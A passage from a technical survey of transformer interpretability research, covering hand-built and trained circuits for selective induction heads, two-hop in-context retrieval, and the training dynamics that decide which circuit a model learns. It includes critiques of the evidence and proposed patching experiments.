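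Language models normally apply a softmax at the end, but the construction leaves it out. D'Angelo and colleagues note that one can put it back by storing $\log P^\top$ in the output matrix instead of $P^\top$, since the softmax then recovers the right row. This works if the third layer copies a single token, but if it copies a mixture, the logarithms of the rows get averaged, which gives a different distribution. With $\beta=1$ in the example, A would get a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.67. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, discuss this mismatch for a related task in which mixtures are the correct answer, and they therefore train their models without a final softmax.

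### When the circuit picks the right lag

Since the scores aren't likelihoods, it isn't obvious that the correct lag ends up with the highest average. Over a long sequence, each average approaches its expected value, so the circuit works if the correct lag has the highest expected score. D'Angelo and colleagues formulate this as Claim 1. If the true lag is $k$, then for every other lag $r$ in the set,

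$$\mathbb E\bigl[\tilde p_{i,r}\bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb E\bigl[\tilde p_{i,k}\bigr].$$

The circuit can pick the lag reliably only if the inequality is strict. If all rows of $P$ are the same, for instance, a tie is unavoidable because nothing in the sequence depends on the lag.

**Two lags.** Here there is a short proof. Let $p$ be the row of $P$ for the true parent and $q$ the row for the token at the other lag. The next token $x$ has probability $p(x)$, so the expected scores are $\sum_x p(x)^2/(p(x)+q(x))$ for the true lag and $\sum_x p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$ for the other. D'Angelo and colleagues compare these sums with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Because $p$ and $q$ both sum to one, the gap can also be written out exactly:

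$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 - p(x)q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)} = \frac12\sum_x \frac{\bigl(p(x)-q(x)\bigr)^2}{p(x)+q(x)} \;\ge\; 0 .$$

It is zero only if the two rows are identical.

For the A and B chain, the gap is 0.495 when the two candidate tokens differ and zero when they are the same. A B A B A B is an unusually easy case because the two always differ. In general, how often they differ depends on the true lag. With lag 2, the last two tokens come from separate chains and differ 4/9 of the time, so the average scores approach 0.61 for lag 2 and 0.39 for lag 1. With lag 1, neighbouring tokens differ only 2/15 of the time, so the correct lag scores only slightly higher, with averages approaching 0.533 for lag 1 and 0.467 for lag 2. At $\beta=10$, lag 1 would then get about 0.66 of the attention however long the sequence became, and raising this to 0.999 would require $\beta=100$.

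The second proof allows any number of lags but requires the tokens at the candidate positions to be independent of each other. Suppose the parent token, at the true lag, is $a$ and the token at another lag is $b$. Independence makes the reverse arrangement equally common, and the other candidates affect both arrangements in the same way. For each possible next token, the true lag's score minus the other lag's score, summed over the two arrangements, is a squared difference divided by a positive number. The true lag's average score therefore can't be lower than the other lag's.

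This condition is restrictive. With lags 1, 2 and 3, it holds when the true lag is 3, because the last three tokens then belong to three different chains. When the true lag is 2, the tokens one and three places back belong to the same chain and are generally dependent. When it is 1, all three tokens do. According to the paper, similar techniques work for symmetric transition matrices. The paper also proves a version of the claim for any set of lags without the normalization, but the first layer's softmax always normalizes, so that version doesn't apply to the circuit as it stands.

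With two lags, the correct one has the higher expected score for every pair of candidate tokens, but with three lags a wrong one can score higher. Suppose there are two possible next tokens. The true parent gives them probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, a second candidate gives 0.4 and 0.6, and a third gives 1 and 0. The third candidate takes a large share of the score when the first token occurs and none when the second occurs, which is where the second candidate scores higher than the true parent. The expected scores are 0.359 for the true lag, 0.378 for the second candidate and 0.263 for the third. A general proof therefore can't treat each combination of tokens separately. It has to show that other combinations always outweigh cases like this one, and how often each combination occurs depends on $P$ itself.

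D'Angelo and colleagues left this proof for future work and tested the claim numerically. They drew 12 lags between 1 and 30, then 1,000 random transition matrices for an alphabet of ten tokens. For every matrix and every true lag, they generated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens and averaged the scores of the last transition. The true lag always scored higher than the best of the other eleven, usually by about 0.02 to 0.035. This lead is substantial because the twelve scores add up to one and therefore average only 0.083.

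That makes the claim plausible for typical matrices, but a counterexample could well depend on special structure that random matrices seldom have, such as a few nearly impossible transitions in particular places. In the abstract, the authors describe convergence to the maximum-likelihood solution as proved, but they acknowledge in the conclusion that their proof covers only the special cases.

### Lags with gaps, and fewer heads

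If the lags aren't consecutive, the first layer needs only a different mask, but the second layer has to avoid new collisions. Two tokens put scores into the same entry whenever the distance between them equals the difference between two lags, so a single head that attends to both mixes their scores.

For lags 1 and 3, the only forbidden distance is 2. Attending to every second token, as before, would select tokens exactly that far apart. D'Angelo and colleagues instead have each head attend to two neighbouring tokens and skip the next two. At position 10, one head attends to positions 10, 9, 6 and 5 and the other to 8, 7 and 4, so two heads are still enough.

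For lags 1, 3 and 4, the forbidden distances are 1, 2 and 3. Any four consecutive tokens therefore conflict with one another, so the construction needs four heads for three lags, the same number as if lag 2 were included. Adding every missing lag between the smallest, $k_{\min}$, and the largest, $k_{\max}$, always works and takes $k_{\max}-k_{\min}+1$ heads. The authors work through these two cases but leave open a general formula for the smallest number of heads.

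For sets with gaps, a different third layer reads the position of each candidate directly instead of the copy of the attention row. This layer also works for unbroken runs, where it gives the same predictor as the original. Two different sets of weights can therefore carry out the same three-stage algorithm.

A model with only one head in the second layer can still use the construction. The head attends to every $K$-th token, so the circuit estimates the lag from only about $1/K$ of the scores and needs a longer sequence to reach the same accuracy. In the example, it would use tokens 4 and 6 and ignore tokens 3 and 5.

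For two lags, the one-head version avoids even this loss. Its third layer uses the scores collected at each candidate position, rather than the scores collected at position 6 for both candidates. Position 6 has the scores of tokens 6 and 4, and position 5 has those of tokens 5 and 3, so together they cover everything. The matrix $C$ now contains negative entries and computes, at each candidate, the average score for its own lag minus the average for the other lag. This gives $0.636$ times the strength of $C$ at position 5 and $-0.778$ times that strength at position 6. A softmax over two items depends only on the difference between them, which is $1.414$, the same as the difference between the two-head version's totals of 1.707 and 0.293. With three or more lags, no single difference settles the choice, and D'Angelo and colleagues give no such one-head version.

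The task itself does not require one head per lag. This construction needs them because its first layer stores each score by the *position* of the earlier token, so the entry for a given lag changes as the sequence advances. D'Angelo and Flammarion keep the same first-layer computation but let heads append a vector that depends on the *distance* to the attended token, which gives each lag its own entry, the same at every position. One head can then average over the whole past without mixing scores for different lags, and their three-layer construction has a single head in each layer. They interpret it as one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method.

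## How closely trained models match the three-layer circuit

Proposition 1 proves that suitable weights exist, but training might not produce them. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo and colleagues therefore trained three-layer models from scratch on sequences with a hidden lag. They compared the trained models with the hand-built circuit on prediction accuracy and on where the heads attended.

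### The training runs

The experiments used two kinds of model. The disentangled transformers had the same architecture as the construction but learned all their weights from data. The standard attention-only transformers had separate query, key and value matrices, with learned token and position embeddings in a shared residual stream of 64 or 128 dimensions. Each sequence had 128 tokens from an alphabet of five, though other alphabet sizes gave the same results. Every training step used 256 newly generated sequences, so the models couldn't do well by memorising the data.

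The main experiments used four sets of lags. The construction needs three heads in its second layer for lags 1 to 3, five for lags 1 to 5, and four for lags 1, 3 and 4. For lags 1 and 3, the special two-lag version needs only one.

D'Angelo and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the model's prediction at each point in the sequence. The true probabilities depend on the sequence's lag, which no predictor knows at the start, so even the Bayesian model average has a positive divergence on short sequences. No other predictor can have a lower divergence on average. The comparison also included the maximum-likelihood rule and the hand-built circuit with $\beta=100$.

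### Equal accuracy

Both kinds of trained model matched the hand-built circuit when they had as many second-layer heads as the construction needs. The hand-built circuit matched maximum likelihood. Both results held for consecutive lags and for lags with gaps.

The result shows that training can reach the circuit's accuracy, but it is little evidence of which method the trained model uses. On a long sequence, any reasonable way of scoring the lags picks the right one and so leads to the same prediction. A model that added up log-likelihoods, as Bayes' rule does, would be as accurate as one that averaged normalized transition probabilities.

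Unusual sequences could distinguish the two methods. Suppose there are two possible lags, three tokens are each four times as likely under lag 2, and one token is a thousand times as likely under lag 1. Bayes' rule multiplies these ratios and favours lag 1 by 1,000 to 64. In the circuit, each of the three tokens adds 0.6 to lag 2's lead and the fourth subtracts only 0.998, so the circuit favours lag 2. Such sequences are too rare to affect an average over random data much, so a researcher would have to construct them. D'Angelo and colleagues report no test of this kind.

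The results for the pair of lags 1 and 3 hint at a difference between the trained models and the hand-built circuit. On short sequences, the trained models came closer to the Bayesian model average than to maximum likelihood, so they apparently had some way to avoid the circuit's early overconfidence at $\beta=100$.

A second-layer head may keep some of its attention on the first few tokens, which contain no evidence about the lag. If this attention equals what $c$ useful tokens would receive, and the head has seen $n$ useful tokens, the scores that reach the third layer are multiplied by $n/(n+c)$. This factor is small at the start and approaches one later, which would have roughly the right effect. The experiments don't test this guess.

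### Models with two layers, and with four or five

For lags 1 to 3, D'Angelo and colleagues also trained standard two-layer models. They tried one head in each layer, three in each, one followed by three, and three followed by one. None of these models solved the task. Adding a fourth or fifth layer to a three-layer model did not change its performance.

One would expect both results if the task has three stages. But the second is weak evidence, because three layers already match maximum likelihood. Extra layers could only have closed the remaining gap to the Bayesian model average, and that gap matters mainly on short sequences.

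D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that two-layer transformers can't solve the task, but their experiment shows only that four arrangements of heads didn't solve it with this training. A failed run can mean that no suitable weights exist, or that gradient descent didn't find them. On higher-order Markov chains, for example, Rajaraman and colleagues succeeded with two-layer, one-head models where Edelman and colleagues had failed, perhaps because they trained longer or added feed-forward layers. D'Angelo and colleagues don't say how many training steps or random starting points they used, so it is hard to tell how thorough their search was.

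An impossibility proof, like the one for induction in small one-layer models, would cover every setting of the weights. D'Angelo and colleagues don't give one for lag selection, and no such proof could cover all two-layer models, because one with enough heads can solve the task by counting if the sequence is long enough.

Counting would work badly on the 128-token sequences used here. A vocabulary of five tokens gives 125 possible contexts of length three, so each context appears about once per sequence on average. A useful lower bound would therefore have to be about accuracy, for example that a two-layer model of a certain size must make errors of at least a certain size at this length.

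### Heads in the second layer

D'Angelo and colleagues trained three-layer models on lags 1 to 5, with one to seven heads in the second layer. Adding heads brought performance closer to maximum likelihood up to five heads, but a sixth and seventh made no difference. The construction also uses five heads, one per lag, and this agreement is more specific than a match in accuracy. However, only the performance gap with fewer than five heads is informative, because models that already match maximum likelihood have little room to improve.

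The agreement also concerns this kind of model more than the task, since D'Angelo and Flammarion later managed with one head per layer.

The one-head models fit the account less well. With lags 1 to 3, the hand-built one-head circuit uses only about 42 of the 125 available scores by the end of a 128-token sequence. Trained one-head models did better than this circuit, so they must use more tokens or use each one better.

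D'Angelo and colleagues looked at the attention maps of models with one, two and three heads for five lags. They found that the first and third layers still looked like the construction, but the second layer seemed to store overlapping information in a way they "could not yet interpret". The single-head circuit from 2026 doesn't explain how these models work, because it relies on distance vectors that the models lack.

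### Similar attention maps

For a task with lags 3, 5 and 7, D'Angelo and colleagues compared the maps of a standard model, a disentangled model and the construction on a sequence with lag 3. They describe the first and third layers as nearly identical in all three. In the second layer, the trained models had diagonal stripes like the construction's, but arranged slightly differently. They made these comparisons by eye, without measuring similarity. In the caption to the maps, however, they name the first and second layers as the closely matching pair.

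D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that the second layer differs because there are many valid ways to collect the scores. For these lags, the scores of two tokens collide if the tokens are 2 or 4 positions apart. Three heads can avoid all such collisions if each attends to every third token, or if each alternates between attending to two neighbouring tokens and skipping the next four. A different map is therefore compatible with the same three-stage algorithm, but it could also come from a different one.

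The third layer's match is the least surprising. To predict well, a model has to use the token at the correct lag, and the obvious way is to attend to it in the last layer. A model could choose the lag by a method other than the circuit's and still have the same third-layer map. The maps do show that the choice depends on the context, because when D'Angelo and colleagues ran the same trained model on sequences with different lags, the third layer's attention moved to the right position each time.

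The match is more informative in the first layer. There, the trained models learned to divide a head's attention among the candidate tokens in proportion to their transition probabilities, as the construction predicts, even though the loss does not directly require this.

Still, the first-layer map doesn't show how later layers use the result. A trained model could use the first head's average of token vectors, which the construction ignores, and its first-layer map would look the same. In the appendix's additional comparisons, the standard model has one head per layer, and its maps again resemble the construction's. Yet with three lags, one-head models predict better than the one-head construction, so the maps miss some difference between them.

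### Recovered weights

Unlike an attention map, which covers only one sequence, the weights apply to every sequence. D'Angelo and colleagues report that the first layer's entries were proportional to $\log P$ in both kinds of model, although neither was initialized with any information about the transition matrix. D'Angelo and Flammarion made a more direct comparison for a related task. They transposed the learned first-layer matrix, applied a softmax to each row, and obtained a close match to the true transition probabilities.

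This is good evidence for the first stage because it shows what determines the attention for every pair of tokens. However, many different matrices produce the same first-layer attention, and only some of them look like $\log P$. For example, adding the same constant to all the scores for one query token changes the matrix, but the constant cancels in the softmax. Even a matrix that looks like $\log P$ shows only that the first layer can compute the scores, not that the rest of the model depends on them.

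### A residual stream that is too narrow

The hand-built circuit gives each of the 128 positions its own entry in the input vector. Standard models with a 64-dimensional residual stream matched the best performance, but they have too few dimensions to do this, so they can't be exact copies of the circuit.

D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that these models found a more efficient way to store and use the scores. Such a way might exist for consecutive lags, because the third layer of the construction adds up every $K$-th entry of each second-layer head's scores. For lags 1 to 3, the model could label each position only with its remainder after division by 3 and store those sums in three entries per head instead of 128. It would still need other position information to find the candidate tokens, but not a separate dimension for every position.

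A model that succeeds at width 64 could therefore use the three stages, and the extra width may come only from the one-hot notation. But researchers can't read the scores directly from a narrow model, since several kinds of information may share the same dimensions. To confirm the stages there, they have to change the model's internal values.

### Interventions that would test each stage

D'Angelo and colleagues report no ablation or activation patching of their trained models. In the published version, they name causal mediation analysis and causal abstraction among their inspirations but apply neither. They changed the number of layers and heads and retrained, which tests what an architecture can learn but not which internal values a particular trained model uses.

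Such tests could use the example with tokens A and B and lags 1 and 2. After A B A B A B, the circuit selects lag 2 and predicts A with probability 0.9.

**Do the first layer's scores influence the choice of lag?** At position 4, the scores are 0.111 for lag 1 and 0.889 for lag 2. In a sequence that begins A A B B, they are reversed. With $\beta=10$, patching the first-layer output at position 4 from this second sequence into the first should reduce the third layer's log odds for lag 2 from 7.07 to 3.18. The averaged token vector at position 4 is the same in both sequences (0.889 of B and 0.111 of A), so in a disentangled model the patch changes only the scores. If the patch had no effect, the model would be choosing the lag in some other way.

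Making the same swap at position 6 tests whether the second layer weighs all useful tokens equally. The circuit does, so this swap should lower the log odds by the same amount as the earlier one. In a model that relied mostly on recent tokens, the swap at position 6 would have a larger effect. Making both swaps should bring the log odds to about −0.7, a slight preference for lag 1.

Patching can test whether the second layer's output carries the choice of lag. The sequence B B B A A A favours lag 1 and ends in A, so the circuit predicts A, as it does for A B A B A B. If the second-layer outputs at position 6 from B B B A A A are patched into the run on A B A B A B, the third layer should switch to lag 1 but still copy from A B A B A B, which ends in B. With $\beta=100$, the prediction should become B with probability 0.8. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain this result, because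 neither sequence leads to that prediction on its own. In a model with one second-layer head, the patch should cover positions 5 and 6 together, because the two-lag construction keeps half of the evidence at each.

**Does the prediction come only from the copied token?** Forcing the third layer to attend to position 6 in A B A B A B should also give B a probability of 0.8. The construction's output matrix does not use what the first two layers send directly to the output, so replacing those values with ones from unrelated sequences should change nothing. If performance fell, the earlier layers would be contributing to the prediction in a way the three-stage account leaves out.

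One could also quantify the visual match between the maps. Replacing a trained model's first-layer attention with the exact normalized transition probabilities should leave its predictions almost unchanged. The same replacement in the second layer would be harder to interpret, because the trained third layer may depend on the pattern the second layer learned. If the predictions got worse, the model might still have the stage but store the scores differently.

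The most useful test of the unexplained one-head models may be to change the scores of one token at a time and record how far the third layer's attention shifts. With lags 1 to 3, attention in the hand-built one-head circuit should shift for only one token in three. In a trained model that uses the whole sequence, it should shift for the others too, and the size of each shift would show how the second layer weights that token.

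## Two-step retrieval, and which circuit training settles on (2025–2026)

The hand-built circuit for lag selection is one way to solve that task, and a trained model could have found another. Something similar happened with a task that requires two look-ups in a row. Theorists had already worked out a three-layer circuit for it, but when researchers at Berkeley trained a model on the task, it learned a different three-layer circuit.

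In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a model links such as A→B and B→C, followed by the query A, for which the right answer is C. They call A the source, B the bridge and C the end of the chain. Each sequence contains five chains that share no symbols. The symbols come from a vocabulary of 30 and change roles from sequence to sequence, so memorising links doesn't help. Links from different chains may be interleaved, but each chain's first link always comes before its second.

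The model had three layers with one attention head each. It also had feed-forward blocks, but skipping all of them left accuracy almost unchanged throughout training, so one can treat it as attention-only.

### Copy, fetch the bridge, fetch the end

With two chains instead of five, a sequence might be A B D E B C E F, followed by the query A. Every two symbols form a link from parent to child, giving A→B, D→E, B→C and E→F. The arrows are not part of the sequence.

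| Layer | Which position attends | Where it attends | What it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child | Its own parent | B records A, E records D, C records B, F records E |
| 2 | The query A | The child whose record is A | B, the bridge |
| 3 | The query A | The child whose record is B | C, the end |

The first two layers form an ordinary induction head. The third layer repeats the look-up, using the bridge fetched by the second layer as its query. Guo and colleagues call this the sequential query mechanism. Each hop takes one layer after the first, so $k$ hops need $k+1$ layers.

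A plain previous-token head would not work in the first layer. In this sequence, D comes straight after the first B but belongs to a different link. If the head copied B to D's position, the third layer would find two matches, D and C. Since parents and children alternate, the head can use positional information to copy the previous token only at the children.

### Guessing among the ends

The model learned this in two stages. By about step 400, it had learned to give the five ends roughly equal probability, and near step 800 its accuracy jumped to almost perfect. Guessing evenly among the five ends gives a loss of 1.61 nats, compared with 3.40 for guessing evenly among all 30 symbols, so the first stage removes more than half of the initial loss.

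In the guessing mechanism, every child attends equally to all the parents before it in the second layer, and the query attends equally to all the children in the third. The information the query collects from each child raises that child's logit and lowers the logits of the earlier parents. A bridge occurs once as a child and once as a parent, so the two effects roughly cancel. Sources occur only as parents before the query, so their logits fall. The ends keep high logits, but these don't distinguish the query's end from the others.

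Guo and colleagues checked this with the logit lens, which applies a model's output matrix to an intermediate vector to see which tokens that vector makes more likely. At step 400, the vector that an end passes on in the third layer added 7.14 to that end's own logit and subtracted 1.55 from the logits of earlier bridges, but changed the logits of later bridges by only −0.02. The suppression therefore depends on what has already occurred in the context, and the model hasn't just memorised that certain symbols are unlikely answers.

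The paper is less consistent about the first layer at this stage. In the main text, the layer has the same copying role before and after the jump, but the appendix describes its attention at step 400 as uniform over all earlier tokens. Position alone separates parents from children, so guessing doesn't require the copies, and uniform attention is at least compatible with the rest of the mechanism.

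### The circuit that theory had proposed

Sanford and colleagues' construction, whose depth grows with $\log k$, joins the links before the query arrives. Guo and colleagues call its two-hop version the double induction head. The first layer copies parents to children as before. In the second layer, the end C, which has B recorded as its parent, attends to the earlier child B and copies the A recorded there. C now holds the source of its chain, so the query A can attend to it directly in the third layer.

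Both circuits need three layers for two hops, so the choice that Guo and colleagues observed doesn't show that training fails to produce a shallower circuit. The double induction head saves layers only on longer chains. Four hops, for example, take four layers instead of five. Sanford and colleagues' four-layer models handled four look-ups, one more than a sequential query could do at that depth, so models do seem able to learn a faster method when layers are scarce.

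Attention maps are more informative here than in many other cases, because a different position attends to the bridge in the second layer of each circuit. In a sequential query, the query attends to the bridge, and in a double induction head, the end does. In the trained model, the query did. The maps still don't show that the third layer depends on the bridge the second layer delivered. Patching could test that, because if the third layer does depend on it, replacing the fetched B with the other chain's bridge, E, should change the answer from C to F. Guo and colleagues report no such test.

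### Testing causes with three parameters

Instead they asked whether the two mechanisms explain the course of training. They had two hypotheses, that guessing causes the slow early phase and that the sequential query causes the jump. To test them, they wrote down a much smaller model containing only the sequential query. It has three trainable numbers: $\alpha$ for the strength of copying in the first layer, $\beta$ for the first look-up and $\gamma$ for the second. With $S(u,M) = e^u/(e^u+M)$ for the attention a token gets when its score is $u$ and $M$ other tokens score zero, the model is

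$$w_1 = S(\alpha, N), \qquad w_2 = S(\beta w_1, 2N), \qquad w_3 = S(\gamma w_1 w_2, 2N), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log S(\xi w_3, V).$$

Here $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the attention to the parent, the bridge and the end. $N$ reflects the length of the context, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $\xi$ is a fixed output strength.

Under gradient descent, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then fell abruptly as all three numbers rose together. The formulas suggest this happened because the small weight $w_1$ multiplies $\beta$ and the even smaller product $w_1w_2$ multiplies $\gamma$, so each number has little effect until the others have grown. The small model showed the abrupt drop but none of the early improvement, which Guo and colleagues take to validate both hypotheses.

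That seems too strong. The simulation shows that forming a sequential query is enough to produce a jump, but a comparable model of the double induction head would probably jump too, because it would also multiply several small strengths together. The simulation is even weaker evidence about the guessing phase. Its equations leave out everything the transformer could learn apart from the sequential query, and any of those omissions could explain why the early improvement is missing. A direct test would be to block guessing in the transformer itself, for instance by stopping children from attending to earlier parents in the second layer, and check whether the early fall in loss disappears while the jump remains.

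### The same task in language models of 2023 and 2024

Guo and colleagues also gave the task to language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all much weaker than the models of late 2026. They wrote each link as a sentence on a topic such as family relations, places or species, using some invented names. With a single chain in the prompt, Llama 2 7B usually gave the right answer. Adding a second, irrelevant chain cut the probability of that answer by about half. With more chains, the model was about as likely to give the end of the right chain as the end of any one of the others.

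They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each. They reasoned that if it had learned a sequential query, it should also cope with more distractions than it had seen in training. The fine-tuned model was highly accurate on prompts of up to five chains. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B resembled Llama 2 when there was one distraction but favoured the correct end more when there were several, while OLMo 7B did worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models were close to the jump.

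The successful prediction rules out a trick that works only with two chains, but it doesn't identify the circuit, since a double induction head would work equally well with additional chains. Guessing equally between the ends doesn't identify the guessing circuit either, because the experiments compared output probabilities and did not examine the heads.

### How training assembles an induction head

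Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025) studied the simpler induction head by training a two-layer disentangled transformer. The model sees $N$ pairs, each an item followed by its label, then sees one of the items again and has to supply its label. For items represented by vectors of length $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 for $D=64$. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, training explores so little of this parameter space that 19 numbers describe all the weights throughout.

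The argument assumes that rotating all the items and labels in the same way leaves the distribution of the training data unchanged. Because of this symmetry, the average gradient has no preferred direction, so each block of a weight matrix that compares tokens can change only by a multiple of the identity matrix. The blocks that compare positions have two free numbers instead of one, because a fixed transformation links each label's position to its item's. In total, the first layer has 3 free numbers, the second has 12 and the output has 4. Weights that all start at zero already have this form, and every gradient step preserves it.

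The proof assumes the zero start and an exact average over all possible data at each step. In practice, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, one for each part of the induction head: the first layer's previous-token attention, the second layer's search and the copying to the output. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three, the induction head formed slightly sooner than when they trained all 19.

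They also proved, for a further simplified version, that the three always develop in reverse order. The output develops first because even untrained attention averages over the context, which contains the right label. Once the output works, attending to that label improves predictions, and the second layer can learn to find it because the untrained first layer already adds a little information about each item to its label. The first layer's attention sharpens last. The process takes time proportional to $N^2$, so longer contexts delay the induction head considerably.

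Hoogland and colleagues saw the opposite order in a small language model, where previous-token heads formed before induction heads. The difference may come from the training data, since knowing the previous token also helps a model predict ordinary text in other ways, such as by recognising common phrases, but has no other use in the pair task.

### When a model has two ways to answer

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extended the proof to attention-only models of any depth and to a family of tasks that includes two-hop retrieval. Each free number now measures the strength of one interpretable connection, such as "attend to the previous position" or "output what the second layer retrieved". The theorem proves that weights that start in this form keep that form during training, provided the value and output matrices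 are fixed. It doesn't prove that randomly initialised weights will acquire the form, although they did move towards it in experiments.

The tasks could now include familiar pairs that a model can memorise, and in a two-layer model this brought in a competitor to the induction head. One connection goes straight from the current token to its usual partner, and it develops first. If a fraction $f_r$ of tokens are rare and a fraction $f_v$ of the common ones have an unusual partner in the current context, memorisation reduces the average gradient for the induction head to about

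$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

of what it would otherwise be. With both fractions at 10 per cent, the induction head gets only 19 per cent of the gradient, because memory already answers the other questions. Repeating the relevant pair $b$ times in a long context has the opposite effect and multiplies this gradient by about $b$.

The researchers then deleted everything from a trained model except selected connections:

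| What remains | Accuracy on new pairs | Accuracy on memorised pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77% | 22% |
| The three induction connections | 75% | 10% |
| The memorising connection | 1% | 99% |

Removing any one of the three induction connections as well reduced accuracy on new pairs to 5 per cent or less. The last column shows that the model had stored the familiar pairs almost perfectly, yet usually got them wrong when the context didn't contain them. The induction head presumably retrieved some other token, which influenced the output more than the stored pair did. A test of the whole model's answers would therefore have missed most of what it had memorised.

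### Three places for one induction head

An induction head needs two layers, so a three-layer model with one head per layer can form one in three ways. All three use the same algorithm and can solve the task. Musat and colleagues trained several thousand such models on sequences of four pairs and a query. The pairs were always new, so memorising them would not help. They varied the initial strength of two connections. One lets layer 2 search the records layer 1 has made, and the other lets layer 3 search the records layer 2 has made.

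To find which circuit training had settled on, they rebuilt each trained model three times, each time keeping only the connections of one candidate circuit, and compared the losses on the same batch of sequences.

| Layer that records the previous token | Layer that searches and copies | Initial connections that tended to favour this circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Both strong |
| 1 | 3 | Layer 2 to layer 1 strong |
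| 2 | 3 | Layer 3 to layer 2 strong |

The circuit in layers 2 and 3 won when its own connections started out strong. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a strong initial connection outside it, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed one from a competing circuit. The researchers' explanation is that the two circuits starting in layer 1 help each other because they share its previous-token attention, while the circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both. If that circuit starts out strong, it can hold back the one in layers 1 and 3, which can allow the one in layers 1 and 2 to win. The training curves of twelve models appear to fit this explanation.

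Knowing that a circuit can solve a task is therefore weak evidence that a given model uses it, even when the data and architecture are the same. For lag selection too, a circuit found in one trained model may be missing from another. Keeping only one candidate circuit at a time is a good way to test which one a model uses, because it measures what each can do alone. But the test requires a complete list of candidates, which this experiment guaranteed by confining training to the seven connections that make up the three circuits. Choosing the circuit with the lowest loss also gives a single answer even when a model uses a mixture.

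Without that restriction, Musat and colleagues found different circuits in two five-layer models trained on a two-hop task. They started with all 1,428 possible connections and repeatedly deleted the one whose removal did the least damage. One model used layers 1, 3 and 4, and the other used layers 1, 2 and 3.

The second circuit joins the links before the query attends to them. In these sequences B→C comes before A→B, so at the B in A→B, the model's second layer can attend back to C and store it there. In the third layer, the query A attends to this B and copies the stored C. This resembles the double induction head, which did not form in Guo and colleagues' training runs. The two studies differ in model depth and link order, and the five-layer models were also trained on intermediate answers, so it is unclear what caused the different results.

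Each circuit had four core connections that a textbook account would include. These alone gave 59 per cent accuracy in the first model and 72 per cent in the second, compared with 94 and 91 per cent for the full models. Adding three connections raised the first circuit's accuracy to 92 per cent, and adding one raised the second's to 84 per cent. The gain in the first model was therefore 33 percentage points, although the study's main text describes the benefit of such additional connections as marginal.

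### A race between recognising and counting

In the Markov experiments of 2024, every sequence had a new transition matrix, so models had to count. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, from April 2026, instead uses a fixed set of $K$ chains with ten tokens each. A model can now also work out which chain it is seeing and recall that chain's matrix from its weights. This needs less context than counting but fails on a new chain. The models had two layers with feed-forward blocks. Across different values of $K$ they showed four phases, though no single model went through all of them:

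| Method | With single-token frequencies | With pairs of neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Count in the context | First phase, for almost any $K$ | Statistical induction head, when $K$ is large enough |
| Recognise a stored chain | Intermediate phase, for small $K$ | Final phase for small $K$, and eventually for medium $K$ |

In the pair-based recognition circuit, the first attention layer and feed-forward block encode each pair of neighbouring tokens, the second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence, and the last feed-forward block uses the average to look up the right probabilities. When the researchers patched the average from one chain's sequence into another chain's sequence, the model predicted according to the first chain's matrix. This circuit depends on its feed-forward blocks, so an attention-only model could not have it in this form.

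Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains went on to recognise chains, while those trained on more formed an induction head. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Of 64 models trained on the same 94 chains from different random starting points, some formed an induction head early and others still had none after 50,000 steps.

The researchers attribute the boundary to competition between the circuits during training. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more influence over the output, and therefore more of the gradient, so a small lead tends to grow. They tested this by changing how quickly each circuit could develop. Slowing the growth of previous-token attention, without altering what the model computes at any step, roughly doubled the number of chains needed for an induction head. Giving the last feed-forward block the identity of the current chain made recognition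 easier to learn and raised the boundary about tenfold. These experiments provide much stronger causal evidence than the three-parameter model of the two-hop task, because the researchers intervened in the training of the transformer itself.

With a medium number of chains ($K$), models first formed an induction head and later replaced it with recognition, which achieves a lower loss on the training chains. The time before this switch grew steeply with $K$. The researchers extrapolate that it would never happen beyond about 7,000 chains, probably because the model can't store and retrieve that many matrices. Someone analyzing the circuit of a medium-$K$ model could therefore find either mechanism, depending on when in training they looked.

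### When position gives the answer away

Training data can also favour a shortcut that gives the right answer on every training sequence. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, used sequences in which a trigger token occurs twice, and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In training, the number $\ell$ of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the first trigger's successor and the second trigger. With $\ell = 3$, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer at position 5. A model can learn to find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it, as an induction head does, or to copy the token about halfway back in the sequence. Both rules are always right in training, but only the induction head works when the two numbers differ.

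They proved that the choice depends on how varied the gaps are. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of gap length $\ell$, the relevant measure is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

Sequences with a given gap strengthen only the positional rule for that gap, while every sequence strengthens the rule to look for the trigger. $R$ is the ratio of the strongest positional rule's signal to the total across all gap lengths. A single gap length gives $R = 1$. Six equally likely lengths from 3 to 8 give 0.27, and six from 13 to 18 give 0.20, so both longer and more varied gaps favor the induction head. With several triggers, the signal for the induction head is split among them, and $R$ has to be below a threshold inversely proportional to the number of triggers for the induction head to form.

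The proof covers a one-layer model that receives the previous token as part of its input and is trained with one large gradient step for each of two weight matrices. Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer with feed-forward layers in the usual way, updating all weights together. As the gaps became more varied, accuracy on sequences with unequal gaps rose and the errors typical of the positional rule became rarer, though the change was less sharp than in the one-layer model.

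## The same three layers read as one step of an optimisation method (2026)

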